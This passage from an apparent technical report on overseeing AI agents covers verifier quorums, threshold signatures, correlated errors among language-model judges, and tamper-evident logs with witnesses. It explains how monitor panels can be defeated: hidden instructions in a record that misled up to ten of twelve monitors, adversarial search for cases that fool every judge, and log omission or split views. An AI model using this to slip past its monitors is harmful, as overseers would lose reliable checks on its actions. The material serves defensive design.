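All of these rules rely on an aggregator that counts honestly. If the operator being examined runs the aggregator, or an intruder takes it over, the relying party has no reason to believe the count. One remedy is to give the job to N nodes and treat a result as final only when q of them have signed it. Up to f nodes may be corrupted, and the corrupted nodes can sign conflicting results for different parties.

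The corrupted nodes may never answer, so the others must be able to finish without them, which means q can be at most N − f.

The nodes must also never produce two conflicting results. Any two groups of q nodes share at least 2q − N members, because there are only N nodes in total. If the groups share at least f + 1 nodes, at least one of those is honest and won't sign two conflicting results. So q must satisfy 2q − N ≥ f + 1.

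Putting the largest permitted q, which is N − f, into the second condition gives N ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 nodes, q must be 2f + 1, and any two groups of that size share at least f + 1 nodes.

Four nodes can withstand one corrupted node if three signatures are needed to make a result final, because any two groups of three share at least two nodes, and at least one of those is honest. With three nodes and two required signatures, two groups might share only one node. If that node is corrupted, it can sign "compliant" with one honest node and "violation" with the other, as long as the two honest nodes have not yet compared results.

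| Corrupted nodes to withstand | Verifiers with a trusted aggregator (2f + 1) | Nodes without one (3f + 1) | Signatures per result without one (2f + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |

The derivation assumes that nobody can forge another node's signature and that the attacker never controls more than f nodes at once. An intruder who takes over one node a month will eventually exceed any fixed limit unless the operator regularly restores nodes from clean copies.

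Network delays affect progress but not consistency, because the overlap argument holds however late messages arrive. A node can't treat silence as proof of a fault, since it can't distinguish a corrupted node from an honest one with a slow connection. To guarantee an eventual result, He and Yu assume partial synchrony, meaning that messages may be late for an unknown period but then arrive within some limit. Castro and Liskov (1999) developed a replication method for such conditions in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, when earlier methods either assumed known network delays or were too slow to use. Their later version, described in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, is safe in networks without known delays, such as the internet.

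Zanolini distinguishes checks of fact, such as whether a payment matches an order, from judgements, such as whether an email is appropriate. A check of fact needs only 2f + 1 verifiers if all the correct ones receive the same evidence, because they will eventually give the same answer. If a relying party waits for f + 1 matching verdicts, at least one comes from a correct verifier, so two relying parties can't reach opposite results. Each relying party can then count the signed verdicts itself. A check needs 3f + 1 verifiers if correct ones may disagree, or if the subject can show them different versions of the evidence.

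A system that has to judge evidence and keep an agreed record of the verdicts can give each job to a separate group. For example, five expensive verifiers could judge the evidence while seven cheap nodes keep the record. Each group can tolerate two corrupted members.

Verifiers can all agree on a wrong result. In an example from He and Yu, a committee of AI validators considers whether to give a software account permission to change a live system. Every validator receives the same request, follows the protocol correctly and signs the same answer, but the committee approves a change that breaks the system's security rules.

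If the same nodes both judge and reach agreement, the system needs extra nodes to allow for honest mistakes. He and Yu show that the number of nodes, N, must be greater than 3f + 2u, where f is the number of corrupted nodes and u is the number of honest nodes whose answers may be missing or unusable. Tolerating one corrupted node takes four nodes if every honest node always answers correctly, and six if one honest answer may be unusable.

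### Threshold signatures and withheld results

A single aggregator can still collect the verifiers' results if it can't forge the outcome. A threshold signature makes this possible because the verifiers hold separate shares of one signing key, and a set number of them must cooperate to sign. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies one widely studied scheme.

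Suppose five verifiers hold shares and any three can sign. The aggregator combines their contributions into one signature, which the relying party checks against one public key. If only two verifiers agree to sign "violation", the aggregator can't produce the signature. Even an intruder who controls the aggregator and two verifiers can't produce a false result unless an honest verifier makes a mistake.

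The threshold involves the same trade-off as k. If it is low, an attacker who steals a few key shares can sign, and if it is high, a few verifiers can prevent any signature by not responding. The signed message also has to identify the task and the time, or the aggregator could present last week's "compliant" verdict as today's. A combined signature doesn't show which verifiers took part, so a relying party that may want to investigate later should also keep the individually signed verdicts.

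A threshold signature doesn't stop an aggregator from collecting three valid contributions for "violation" and then discarding them. The harm depends on how the relying party treats silence. If it proceeds unless it receives an alarm, withholding the alarm hides the violation. If it proceeds only after receiving a signed "compliant", the aggregator can stop the work but can't make a violation look like compliance.

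The safer arrangement needs a deadline, after which the relying party treats the task as unverified. The deadline has to be longer than the normal delays of honest verifiers and the network, or good tasks will fail. Zanolini points out that a refusal at the deadline proves only that the approvals did not arrive. The relying party should therefore record "unverified" separately from "violation". Otherwise an attacker could fabricate a violation by withholding messages.

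Using several aggregators makes withholding harder. Each verifier sends its contribution to all of them, and any one can deliver the signature. Since none can forge a result, most of them don't need to be honest. If the attacker may control g of them, g + 1 are enough. Two aggregators run by different organisations can withstand the loss of one, but each verifier must send every message twice. The second aggregator doesn't help if the subject controls the network connection through which the relying party hears from both, although the relying party would still notice at the deadline that something was missing.

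### What replication costs in practice

SAGA's central Provider, which decides which AI agents may contact each other, is a good example of what this protection requires. Its records change constantly as users register, edit their contact policies and use up their allowances, so its copies must agree on the order of changes as well as on individual facts. The usual design keeps 2f + 1 copies, which is enough if copies fail only by crashing. Laws and colleagues designed SAGA-BFT, which uses 3f + 1 copies of both the database and the software that makes the decisions.

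The researchers compared Byzantine replication with two lower-overhead defences that detect a corrupted Provider but don't prevent its errors. SAGA-MON compares the requests and replies on the network with the changes in the database. In SAGA-AUD, users send test requests whose correct answers they already know. The table also includes a hybrid, SAGA-HYB, in which one of the Provider's ten parts uses Byzantine replication and the rest use monitoring.

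| Version | Effect on a corrupted Provider | Throughput compared with the original | Provider's delay per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA with crash-tolerant copies | None | 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| SAGA-MON | Detects false decisions | About 95% | 0.3 seconds |
| SAGA-AUD | Detects false decisions | About 85% | 0.3 seconds |
| SAGA-BFT | Prevents false decisions | About 1% | 2.5 seconds |
| SAGA-HYB | Prevents them in one part, detects them in the others | Not reported | 0.6 seconds on average |

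The throughput figures are for the most common kind of request. SAGA-BFT was slow mainly because its copies exchange several rounds of messages before they accept a change. The number of messages per change grows in proportion to the number of copies in the crash-tolerant design, but often grows with the square of that number in Byzantine protocols, because every copy has to hear from every other.

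The 1 percent figure is a rough indication of the performance gap, not a precise measurement. Laws and colleagues ran all the copies on one machine. They also used different database products for the two designs, RethinkDB for the original and BigchainDB for SAGA-BFT, so some of the gap may come from the products rather than the protocol. The tests replicated only the database, and a system that also replicated the decision software would probably be slower. Raising the number of faulty copies that each design could withstand from one to three reduced throughput only slightly.

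Delay was a smaller problem. Laws and colleagues estimated the time for three tasks with agents in Europe and Asia and the Provider in the United States. Language model processing took about 8 seconds for scheduling a meeting, 19 for an expense report and 34 for a blog post. SAGA-BFT took about 2.5 seconds to arrange the contact, 2.1 seconds more than the original. The extra time lengthens the meeting task by about 23 percent and the blog post by 6 percent. Since the agents then talk directly, a long conversation may have this delay only once.

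The estimate assumes that all copies of the database are on the same local network. If one administrator's password controls four copies, that administrator can corrupt all four. Copies that belong to separate organisations in different places would be harder for one attacker to take over, but messages between them would take longer to arrive.

A busy service could therefore tolerate the delay more easily than the loss of capacity. If each replicated Provider handles 1 percent of the original load, an operator would need roughly a hundred of them, with four copies each, to serve the same users. SAGA-MON avoids this overhead and works with 2f + 1 copies because it assumes that its monitor is trustworthy and receives complete records. This brings back a trusted component, which then needs protection. SAGA-MON also allows a short period in which a false decision takes effect before anyone detects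 it.

SAGA-HYB uses resource-intensive protection only where a false decision would do the most harm. It divides users and agents among shards, which are separate parts of the Provider, and a router sends each request to the shard that holds the relevant records. Agents with access to highly sensitive data go on a shard with Byzantine replication, and those with moderate needs go on a monitored shard. Low-risk agents can use a shard that only survives crashes. If an attacker takes over one of ten shards, about a tenth of the records are at risk.

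The delay averages 0.6 seconds, but contacting an agent on the replicated shard still takes about 2.5 seconds, while contacting one on the other nine shards takes well under half a second. The replicated shard also still has low capacity, so the hybrid works only if sensitive agents receive a small share of the requests. An operator who puts every important customer there will soon have the original problem again.

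The division also creates new points of attack. All traffic passes through the router, which could drop requests even if every shard works correctly. A sensitive agent's contact policy also protects it only if the identities it refers to are genuine. Suppose a hospital's agent is on the replicated shard and accepts requests from a partner's agents, which are registered on an ordinary shard. An attacker who corrupts the ordinary shard could register a false agent under the partner's name, and the replicated shard might then let it in while applying the hospital's policy correctly. The operator therefore has to identify the other records a sensitive agent depends on and move them to the replicated shard as well.

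## Keeping verifiers from failing together

The earlier detection rates for five verifiers are based on the assumption that honest verifiers make mistakes independently, but real ones often don't. If all five run the same language model, a record worded to mislead that model may fool all of them. The relying party then receives five valid signatures on a false verdict, which are no stronger evidence than one signature would be.

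### How one shared weakness limits the group

Suppose K verifiers each miss a violation with probability p, and the system misses it only if all of them do. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is pᴷ. Prifti and colleagues add a number, ρ (rho), for the share of cases in which the verifiers depend on a common weakness. In those cases they all miss together or all succeed together, so the group does no better than one verifier. In the other cases they err independently. The chance that all of them miss is then:

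ρp + (1 − ρ)pᴷ

The table gives the result when each verifier misses 20 percent of violations.

| ρ | 3 verifiers | 5 verifiers | 20 verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0.03% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The miss rate can't fall below ρp, however many verifiers the designer adds. At ρ = 0.3, going from three verifiers to twenty lowers the miss rate by about half a percentage point, while keeping three and cutting ρ to 0.1 lowers it by almost four points.

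The formula applies when one report of a violation is enough to raise the alarm. If two of three verifiers must report it, the miss rate is 10.4 percent with independent errors and 13.3 percent at ρ = 0.3. Shared weaknesses matter less under this rule, mainly because the miss rate is already high with independent errors.

Prifti and colleagues chose ρ = 0.3 as an illustration and left the real value open. In this model, ρ equals the correlation between any two verifiers' errors, so measured correlations give some idea of its real value.

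### Programs written separately

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The high reliability expected of this method depends on the versions failing independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each version only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a reference program.

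Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent errors would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the 1,255 cases, eight versions failed. About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one version, and students at both universities made these shared faults. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees. At least two programmers handled only one of these angles.

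Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 versions failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

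Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counted the shared failures among the Pascal, Python and Rust versions separately and found 426, 424 and 424. Since there were only 429 in total, at least 416 cases must have caused two or more versions to fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. A vague compliance rule could likewise cause a group of verifiers to fail together, because they would all read the same rule.

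Voting still helped. The average version failed on 387 cases, while the average group of three failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed at all. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that a majority vote among five versions raised average reliability on 224 programming problems from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 percent of the gain that independent errors would have given. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30 percent.

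### Language models that make the same mistakes

Checking an agent's record is more like answering a question than writing a program, and the evidence that models fail together is stronger for questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models were wrong on about a third of the questions. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

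Kohli converts the average correlation between judges into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation, ρ, was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and a debatable answer key can make several models look wrong at once. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent ones.

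The usual ways of adding variety made little difference. Rewording the prompt changed almost nothing, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Models from the same company had a correlation only 0.05 higher than models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels for online shops, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

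Results on other tasks are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. That measure probably overstates how much their failures overlap, since two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors.

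Using better models may not keep verifiers from failing together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models, found that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones agree more often. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as capability rises. Both studies predate today's models, so a designer should check whether the trend holds for current models before relying on it.

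These results don't justify going back to a single verifier. Identifying the best single model in these tests requires an answer key, and an attacker who corrupts a lone verifier controls every verdict. Even if a group of nine is only as accurate as two independent verifiers, its five honest members can still outvote four corrupted ones on a case that all five get right.

### The Honest Quorum Problem

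In the earlier example, a committee wrongly approved new permissions for a software account. He and Yu call this kind of failure the Honest Quorum Problem, in which enough verifiers to form a quorum sign a false verdict although nobody has corrupted them. "Honest" means only that the verifiers follow the protocol. They may still share a model, a prompt, training data, a search tool or a source of evidence.

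He and Yu prove that no rule based only on counting signatures can prevent this. The system also needs a definite check of the facts, a trusted verifier, evidence that settles the question, or a limit on how many honest verifiers are likely to err together. For this limit, they use the two allowances for honest mistakes described earlier, which they call budgets. The budget e covers coherent wrong endorsement, in which honest verifiers sign the same false verdict. The budget u covers unusable support for a true verdict, which includes mistaken rejections, abstentions, late answers and answers in a form that doesn't match the others.

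Each budget has a stated risk. If e is 3 at a risk of 5 percent, more than three honest verifiers may sign the same false verdict in up to 5 percent of cases. If u has the same risk, both limits hold together at least 90 percent of the time.

With N verifiers, up to f of them corrupted, and q signatures needed for a verdict, the conditions are:

| Property | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
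| Validity | A false verdict can't collect enough signatures | q > f + e |
| Agreement | Two conflicting verdicts can't both collect enough | 2q − N > f |
| Liveness | A true verdict can collect enough | q ≤ N − f − u |

Suppose two of ten verifiers are corrupted and up to three honest ones may be mistaken (e = 3). Validity requires more than five signatures, so q must be at least 6. Agreement requires 2q > 12, so q must be at least 7. Liveness requires q ≤ 8 − u, so with q = 7, at most one honest verifier may fail to give a usable answer. The agreement condition doesn't include e because a mistaken honest verifier still signs only one verdict. If e and u are both 0, the conditions reduce to the familiar 3f + 1 bound.

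Seven signatures would allow e to rise to 4. If e is 5, the system needs eight signatures and can't lose any honest answers. If e is 6, no value of q works.

These limits also determine how much the verifiers can safely share. In the same example, a trick that fools one model can't produce a false verdict if at most four honest verifiers run that model and no others make the same mistake. Outages set a tighter limit. If a supplier that hosts two honest verifiers goes offline while the two corrupted verifiers stay silent, only six can sign, which is too few for a verdict until the supplier returns.

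Copies of one model are the worst case. He and Yu prove that if the copies can reach the quorum by themselves, the risk of a false verdict is at least the chance that something fools that model, however many copies the operator adds. They illustrate this with invented figures for seven verifiers, one of them corrupted. If all seven are copies, with e = 5 and u = 2, validity requires seven signatures, but the operator can count on only four. A mixed group with e = 2 and u = 1 works if q is 5.

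### Choosing verifiers that differ

Each kind of variety removes a different shared failure, and each leaves something in common.

| What to vary | Shared failure it can remove | What the verifiers may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A mistake peculiar to one model | Training data and widespread errors |
| Supplier | An outage or an unannounced update | An underlying model that both suppliers use |
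| Operator | One insider or stolen password that controls several verifiers | The same misreading of the evidence |
| Jurisdiction | One government that can compel several operators | All of the technology |
| Code | A bug in the program that reads the records | The specification and common software libraries |
| Evidence | A false or outdated source | The recorder, if only one captured the event |

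Using different operators or jurisdictions mainly reduces f, the number of verifiers an attacker can control. It does little to reduce e, since ten independent organisations that rent the same model will misread the same record. Using different models may reduce e, but it won't reduce f if one administrator runs all the verifiers.

Brand names don't reliably show whether two models are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Buyers can ask suppliers which model they build on and require notice before it changes, but they usually can't inspect the training data.

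If the budget allows only one change, the evidence favours using different models, which Nogueira and colleagues found had much more effect than using different prompts or programming languages. Adding a different kind of verifier may help more than adding a different model. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same questions, about twice as many as the panel of models. A fixed program that compares file names with a list of permitted files has its own faults, but persuasive text in the record won't change its answer.

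Verifiers can also examine different evidence. As Chu's argument about layers implies, verifiers that all read only the tool-call log will all miss whatever it omits. One verifier could check that log while another checks network traffic from a separate recorder. However, if only the second can detect a particular violation, a majority rule will discard its report. The designer has to let that verifier raise an alarm alone for such violations, preferably with evidence that others can check.

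Variety among verifiers has drawbacks. More outside companies get to read sensitive records, and a verifier without the right tools or expertise may often abstain, which raises u. Different code can also interpret the same rule differently. In He and Yu's example, one program may read a wildcard in a cloud storage policy as including every subfolder, while another doesn't. Two verifiers could then sign the same approval but interpret what it permits differently. The rule needs one agreed meaning before several programs can check it independently.

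### Estimating shared failure from test data

The designer can measure how often verifiers fail together by giving all of them the same cases with known answers. Missed violations and false alarms need separate tests, because verifiers may make one kind of error together but not the other.

Take 1,000 known violations, of which verifier A misses 100 and verifier B misses 80. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 100 × 80 / 1,000 = 8. Suppose they both miss 40. The correlation is then the excess joint miss rate divided by the largest spread the two error rates allow:

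ρ = (0.04 − 0.10 × 0.08) / √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 0.39

Some of the excess arises because certain cases are hard for everyone. That helps explain the failures but doesn't make the group any safer. Knight and Leveson point out that what matters in operation is that the versions fail on the same input, whatever the reason.

Pairwise correlations alone don't determine e. For example, two groups might each have three verifiers that individually miss half of all violations. In the first group, every violation gets past either none of the verifiers or exactly two. In the second, every violation gets past either exactly one or all three. If the possible combinations of misses are equally likely within each group, any two verifiers in the same group have a correlation of zero. But no violation gets past all three verifiers in the first group, while a quarter do in the second.

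The same difficulty appears in Kohli's data. With an average error rate of 0.32 and a correlation of 0.39, the common-shock formula predicts that all nine judges will be wrong on about 13 percent of questions. They were all wrong on 5.1 percent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.16. The formula overestimated joint failures here, but it could underestimate them with other verifiers.

A better method is to count, for each test case, how many honest verifiers gave the same wrong verdict. If more than three gave it in 2 percent of cases, e = 3 meets a 5 percent risk target in the sample. The true rate may be higher than the sample's, so He and Yu set the threshold using the upper end of a confidence interval. They also recommend changing one thing at a time, such as the model or the evidence source, and leaving whole families of tasks out of the calibration to test whether the estimate holds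 on unfamiliar work.

### When an adversary chooses the case

An ordinary test estimates how often all the verifiers in a group fail on typical cases, but an adversary needs to find only one such failure. All nine of Kohli's judges failed on the same 51 questions, which made up 5.1 percent of the test. Someone with private access to the same models could expect to find such a question after about twenty random tries. If the models answered consistently, that person could then reuse it to fool the whole panel every time.

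An adversary can also make verifiers fail together in a way that the ordinary test did not cover. Instructions hidden in a document that every verifier reads may mislead all of them, even if they usually make different mistakes. In the invoice experiment described earlier, a misleading note fooled up to ten of Zanolini's twelve monitors. A group that needs seven signatures and has two corrupted members would fail if such a note fooled five of the others.

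He and Yu therefore include attacks in the calibration, among them poisoned evidence, ambiguous rules, hidden instructions and traps for a particular model family. If an adversary can choose the case, the budget has to hold for every case they could choose, not just on average over typical work. He and Yu also suggest counting the verifiers an attacker can influence as part of f. This is necessary if the attack can make a verifier sign conflicting verdicts. If it only makes the verifier misjudge the record, raising e is enough and restricts the threshold less. With ten verifiers, two of them already corrupted, the system can tolerate four misled ones if they are counted in e, but counting them in f would raise f to 6 and leave no workable threshold.

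A more basic objection is that the failures that matter most may be too rare to measure. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that separately written programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high. The rarer the failure, the more tests are needed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that more than e verifiers err together in under 5 percent of cases takes 59 random tests in which this never happens. A limit of 1 percent takes 299 tests, and a limit of one in a million takes about three million, each with an answer known to be reliable.

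He and Yu accept much of this. They write that a few hundred examples can't support a one-in-a-million claim, and that an operator should report the weakest limit the data support or admit that the sample is too small. For models whose origins are hidden, they suggest adding a margin for unknown common causes or using inequalities that hold however the errors depend on one another. These inequalities give loose limits. If an average of 0.5 honest verifiers err per case, Markov's inequality, the simplest, guarantees only that four or more err together in at most 12.5 percent of cases. The average also comes from the tested workload, so an adversary can invalidate it by choosing unusual cases.

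These answers make the budgets useful for comparing groups and for claims at the level of one case in twenty or one in a hundred, but not for claiming that a group will almost never approve a catastrophic action. He and Yu give illustrative figures and haven't yet measured the budgets of a working group. They recommend a stricter threshold of N − f signatures, or a human decision, when an estimate expires or a model changes. With ten verifiers and two corrupted, all eight honest ones must sign, so a single timeout among them sends the case to a person.

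## Protecting the records and rules that verifiers rely on

If nine verifiers all read the same false record, they will reach the same false verdict and sign it with valid signatures, even if they are honest and competent and share no model, supplier or administrator.

Stuxnet, a malicious program built to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, put the plant's operators in this position. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, reconstructed the method from the program's code. A protection system served the plant's thousands of fragile centrifuges, isolating the ones that failed and releasing gas when the pressure rose too high. An early version of Stuxnet infected the system's controllers and placed itself between the sensors and the legitimate control program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed the valves that let gas out.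 The pressure in the centrifuges rose, but the control-room screens and automatic alarms still received normal readings. The control program kept running on the false inputs, and its commands no longer had any effect.

*Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that Symantec's analysts found the same two stages, recording and replay. Stuxnet first waited about 30 days for the plant to run steadily, so that it would record ordinary readings. The code shows what the attackers intended, but Langner considers the damage unclear.

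A later version, which changed the speed of the rotors, suspended the control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating and stayed at their normal values. Langner corrects the many accounts that say this version also replayed old readings. It slowed the rotors from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120, and Langner thinks staff in the hall could have heard this, without relying on the infected controllers, if they had taken off their ear protection.

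Extra checkers would not have helped the operators, and the same is true of AI agents. Kahani and colleagues wrote their privacy rules in three languages and confirmed that all three versions agreed on every record. But all three used the same labels for personal data, so their agreement doesn't show that the labels were right.

### Four ways a record can fail

Take the agent that opened a restricted database of patient records. Its log can mislead a verifier in four ways:

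- **Alteration.** Someone changes the entry so that it names a harmless file.
- **Deletion.** Someone removes the entry.
- **Omission.** The recorder never writes the entry. Stuxnet did this to the real pressure readings and supplied false ones in their place.
- **Equivocation.** The operator gives the hospital a log without the entry and the regulator a log with it.

Designers usually start with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value called a hash, often 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the data changes the hash, and if the function is secure, nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

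In a hash chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)
h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Editing or removing entry 2 changes h₂, and therefore h₃. A verifier who saved the original h₃ can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. Without a saved hash, the verifier can't detect the change, because an attacker who controls the log can recompute every later hash and produce a consistent chain. A saved hash doesn't protect later entries, so if the verifier last saved one at noon, an attacker can still change the afternoon's entries without being detected.

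Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that entry 2 belongs to a chain of a million entries, the verifier has to process all the later ones, which may include confidential records it has no reason to see.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes these checks much shorter. With eight entries, the log software hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash is left. This final hash, the root, depends on every entry. The operator signs the root together with the number of entries to create a checkpoint, which is a snapshot of the log.

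An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 3, the verifier needs only three hashes from the operator: the hash of entry 4, the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the signed root. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about twenty hashes, or 640 bytes.

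A consistency proof shows that a newer version of a log still contains everything in an older one, in the same order. Suppose the verifier kept the root for the first four entries and now receives a root for eight. The operator supplies the hash covering entries 5 to 8. The verifier hashes the old root together with that hash and compares the result with the new root. If anyone had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the result wouldn't match the new root. Other log sizes need a few more hashes.

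| Failure | Hash chain | Merkle log | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alteration | Detects it if someone kept a later hash | Detects it if someone kept a later checkpoint | Copies of hashes or checkpoints outside the operator's control |
| Deletion | Same as for alteration | Same as for alteration | Same as for alteration |
| Omission | Misses it | Misses it | A second, independent record |
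| Equivocation | Misses it unless the parties compare hashes | Misses it unless the parties compare checkpoints | Independent witnesses |

Neither method detects an omission, because both use only the entries the recorder wrote. A log that leaves out the access to the patient database still has a correct root, and every proof drawn from it will pass verification.

A designer can narrow this gap by making an action depend on its own log entry. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a service that looks up people's encryption keys by email address. The user's program rejects any key that arrives without an inclusion proof, which shows that the key is in the log, so the operator can't hand out a false key without leaving a permanent record of it. A patient database could likewise refuse to open a file until it receives proof that the request is in the log. This method covers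 only the actions that go through such a check.

An inclusion proof also doesn't show that an entry is the latest one on its subject, as Valsorda acknowledges. If entry 100 gave an agent permission to open the database and entry 200 withdrew it, the proof for entry 100 is still valid. For now, a verifier has to read the whole log to be sure an entry is the latest.

Permanent logs are awkward for confidential data because nobody can remove an entry. Valsorda's log therefore holds hashes of the keys, while the originals stay in an ordinary database. The service saves each original before logging its hash, since losing the original would look the same as hiding a malicious key. If the data is guessable, such as an email address or a patient number, an attacker can often recover it from a plain hash by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. Valsorda replaces the plain hash with a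 keyed version that only the service can compute but anyone can check.

### Witnesses who co-sign the log

A log operator can produce valid Merkle proofs for two different versions of the same log. The operator could show one version to the hospital and the other to the regulator, sign checkpoints for both, and pass every check that either party makes alone.

Witnesses make it much harder to show different verifiers conflicting versions of a log. A witness is an outside service that receives each new checkpoint, checks the consistency proof against the last checkpoint it signed for that log, and adds its own signature if the proof is valid. A witness that has signed one version will not sign a conflicting one, and verifiers reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Running a witness takes few resources because it stores only the latest checkpoint of each log and never needs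 to read the entries. It can therefore serve a hospital without access to patient data.

According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting a split view takes several. The reason, according to a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging software signatures, is that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that witness. If users and monitors (the people or programs that read the log for suspicious entries) trust entirely different witnesses, the operator can give each group its own version, according to another message on the list.

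The two groups therefore need at least one honest witness in common, like the overlapping groups of nodes that sign results without a trusted aggregator. If there are N witnesses, f of them dishonest, and users require c signatures and monitors m, the condition is:

c + m − N ≥ f + 1

In Valsorda's example, users require signatures from 3 of 10 witnesses, so monitors must see signatures from at least 8. That guarantees only one witness in common, so it works only if that witness is honest. Monitors need one more signature for each dishonest witness the system has to withstand.

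By this rule, Valsorda's own service has a weakness. The service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the company Mullvad, and Geomys, which also runs the service. The monitoring tool also accepts any two signatures, so users and monitors may have only one witness in common. If Geomys turned dishonest, it could show users one version of the records, signed by its own witness and TrustFabric's, and show monitors another, signed by its own witness and Mullvad's. Requiring all three signatures for monitoring would prevent this, but one offline witness could then hold up the monitors.

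An operator can also mislead monitors by giving them an old checkpoint. Sigsum (2021) describes an attack in which the operator keeps sending a monitor the same genuine checkpoint while the log grows. A user accepts a malicious new entry because its proof is valid, but the monitor never sees the entry. Neither the log nor the witnesses have signed anything false, so nobody can prove misconduct afterwards. Adding a timestamp to each witness signature fixes this by letting the monitor reject a checkpoint that is too old. Valsorda's first version lacked this check, and adding it took about 15 lines of code.

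Even if an agent's log is fully witnessed, someone still has to read the entries and notice, for example, that one records access to patient records. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from the check that the entries themselves are safe to rely on, and warns that people often do some of the checks and assume they have done them all.

### Certificate Transparency and current practice

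Certificate Transparency uses public logs to record the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the real website. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue these certificates, submit them to the logs, where website owners can look for certificates they didn't request. Let's Encrypt, one such authority, submits every certificate it issues and runs its own logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

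Browsers in this system accept a log's signed promise to include a certificate, without checking an inclusion proof. A dishonest log could sign the promise and leave the certificate out. Valsorda also considers the system's protection against split views weaker than that of newer logs with witnesses.

A proposed replacement builds the logging into the certificate itself. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, sets out the format. Each authority logs what it issues, and outside mirrors copy the log and co-sign it. According to a discussion of the design, *Merkle Tree Certificates (a.k.a. Photosynthesis)*, if an authority produced two versions of its log, each mirror could copy and co-sign only one of them. Browsers would reject a version without enough mirrors, and monitors could read any version that had enough. Chrome already requires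 mirror signatures on one type of certificate in its test programme and asks participants to run a mirror. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes a new authority for the format. Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, reports that the authority will start issuing certificates in early 2027.

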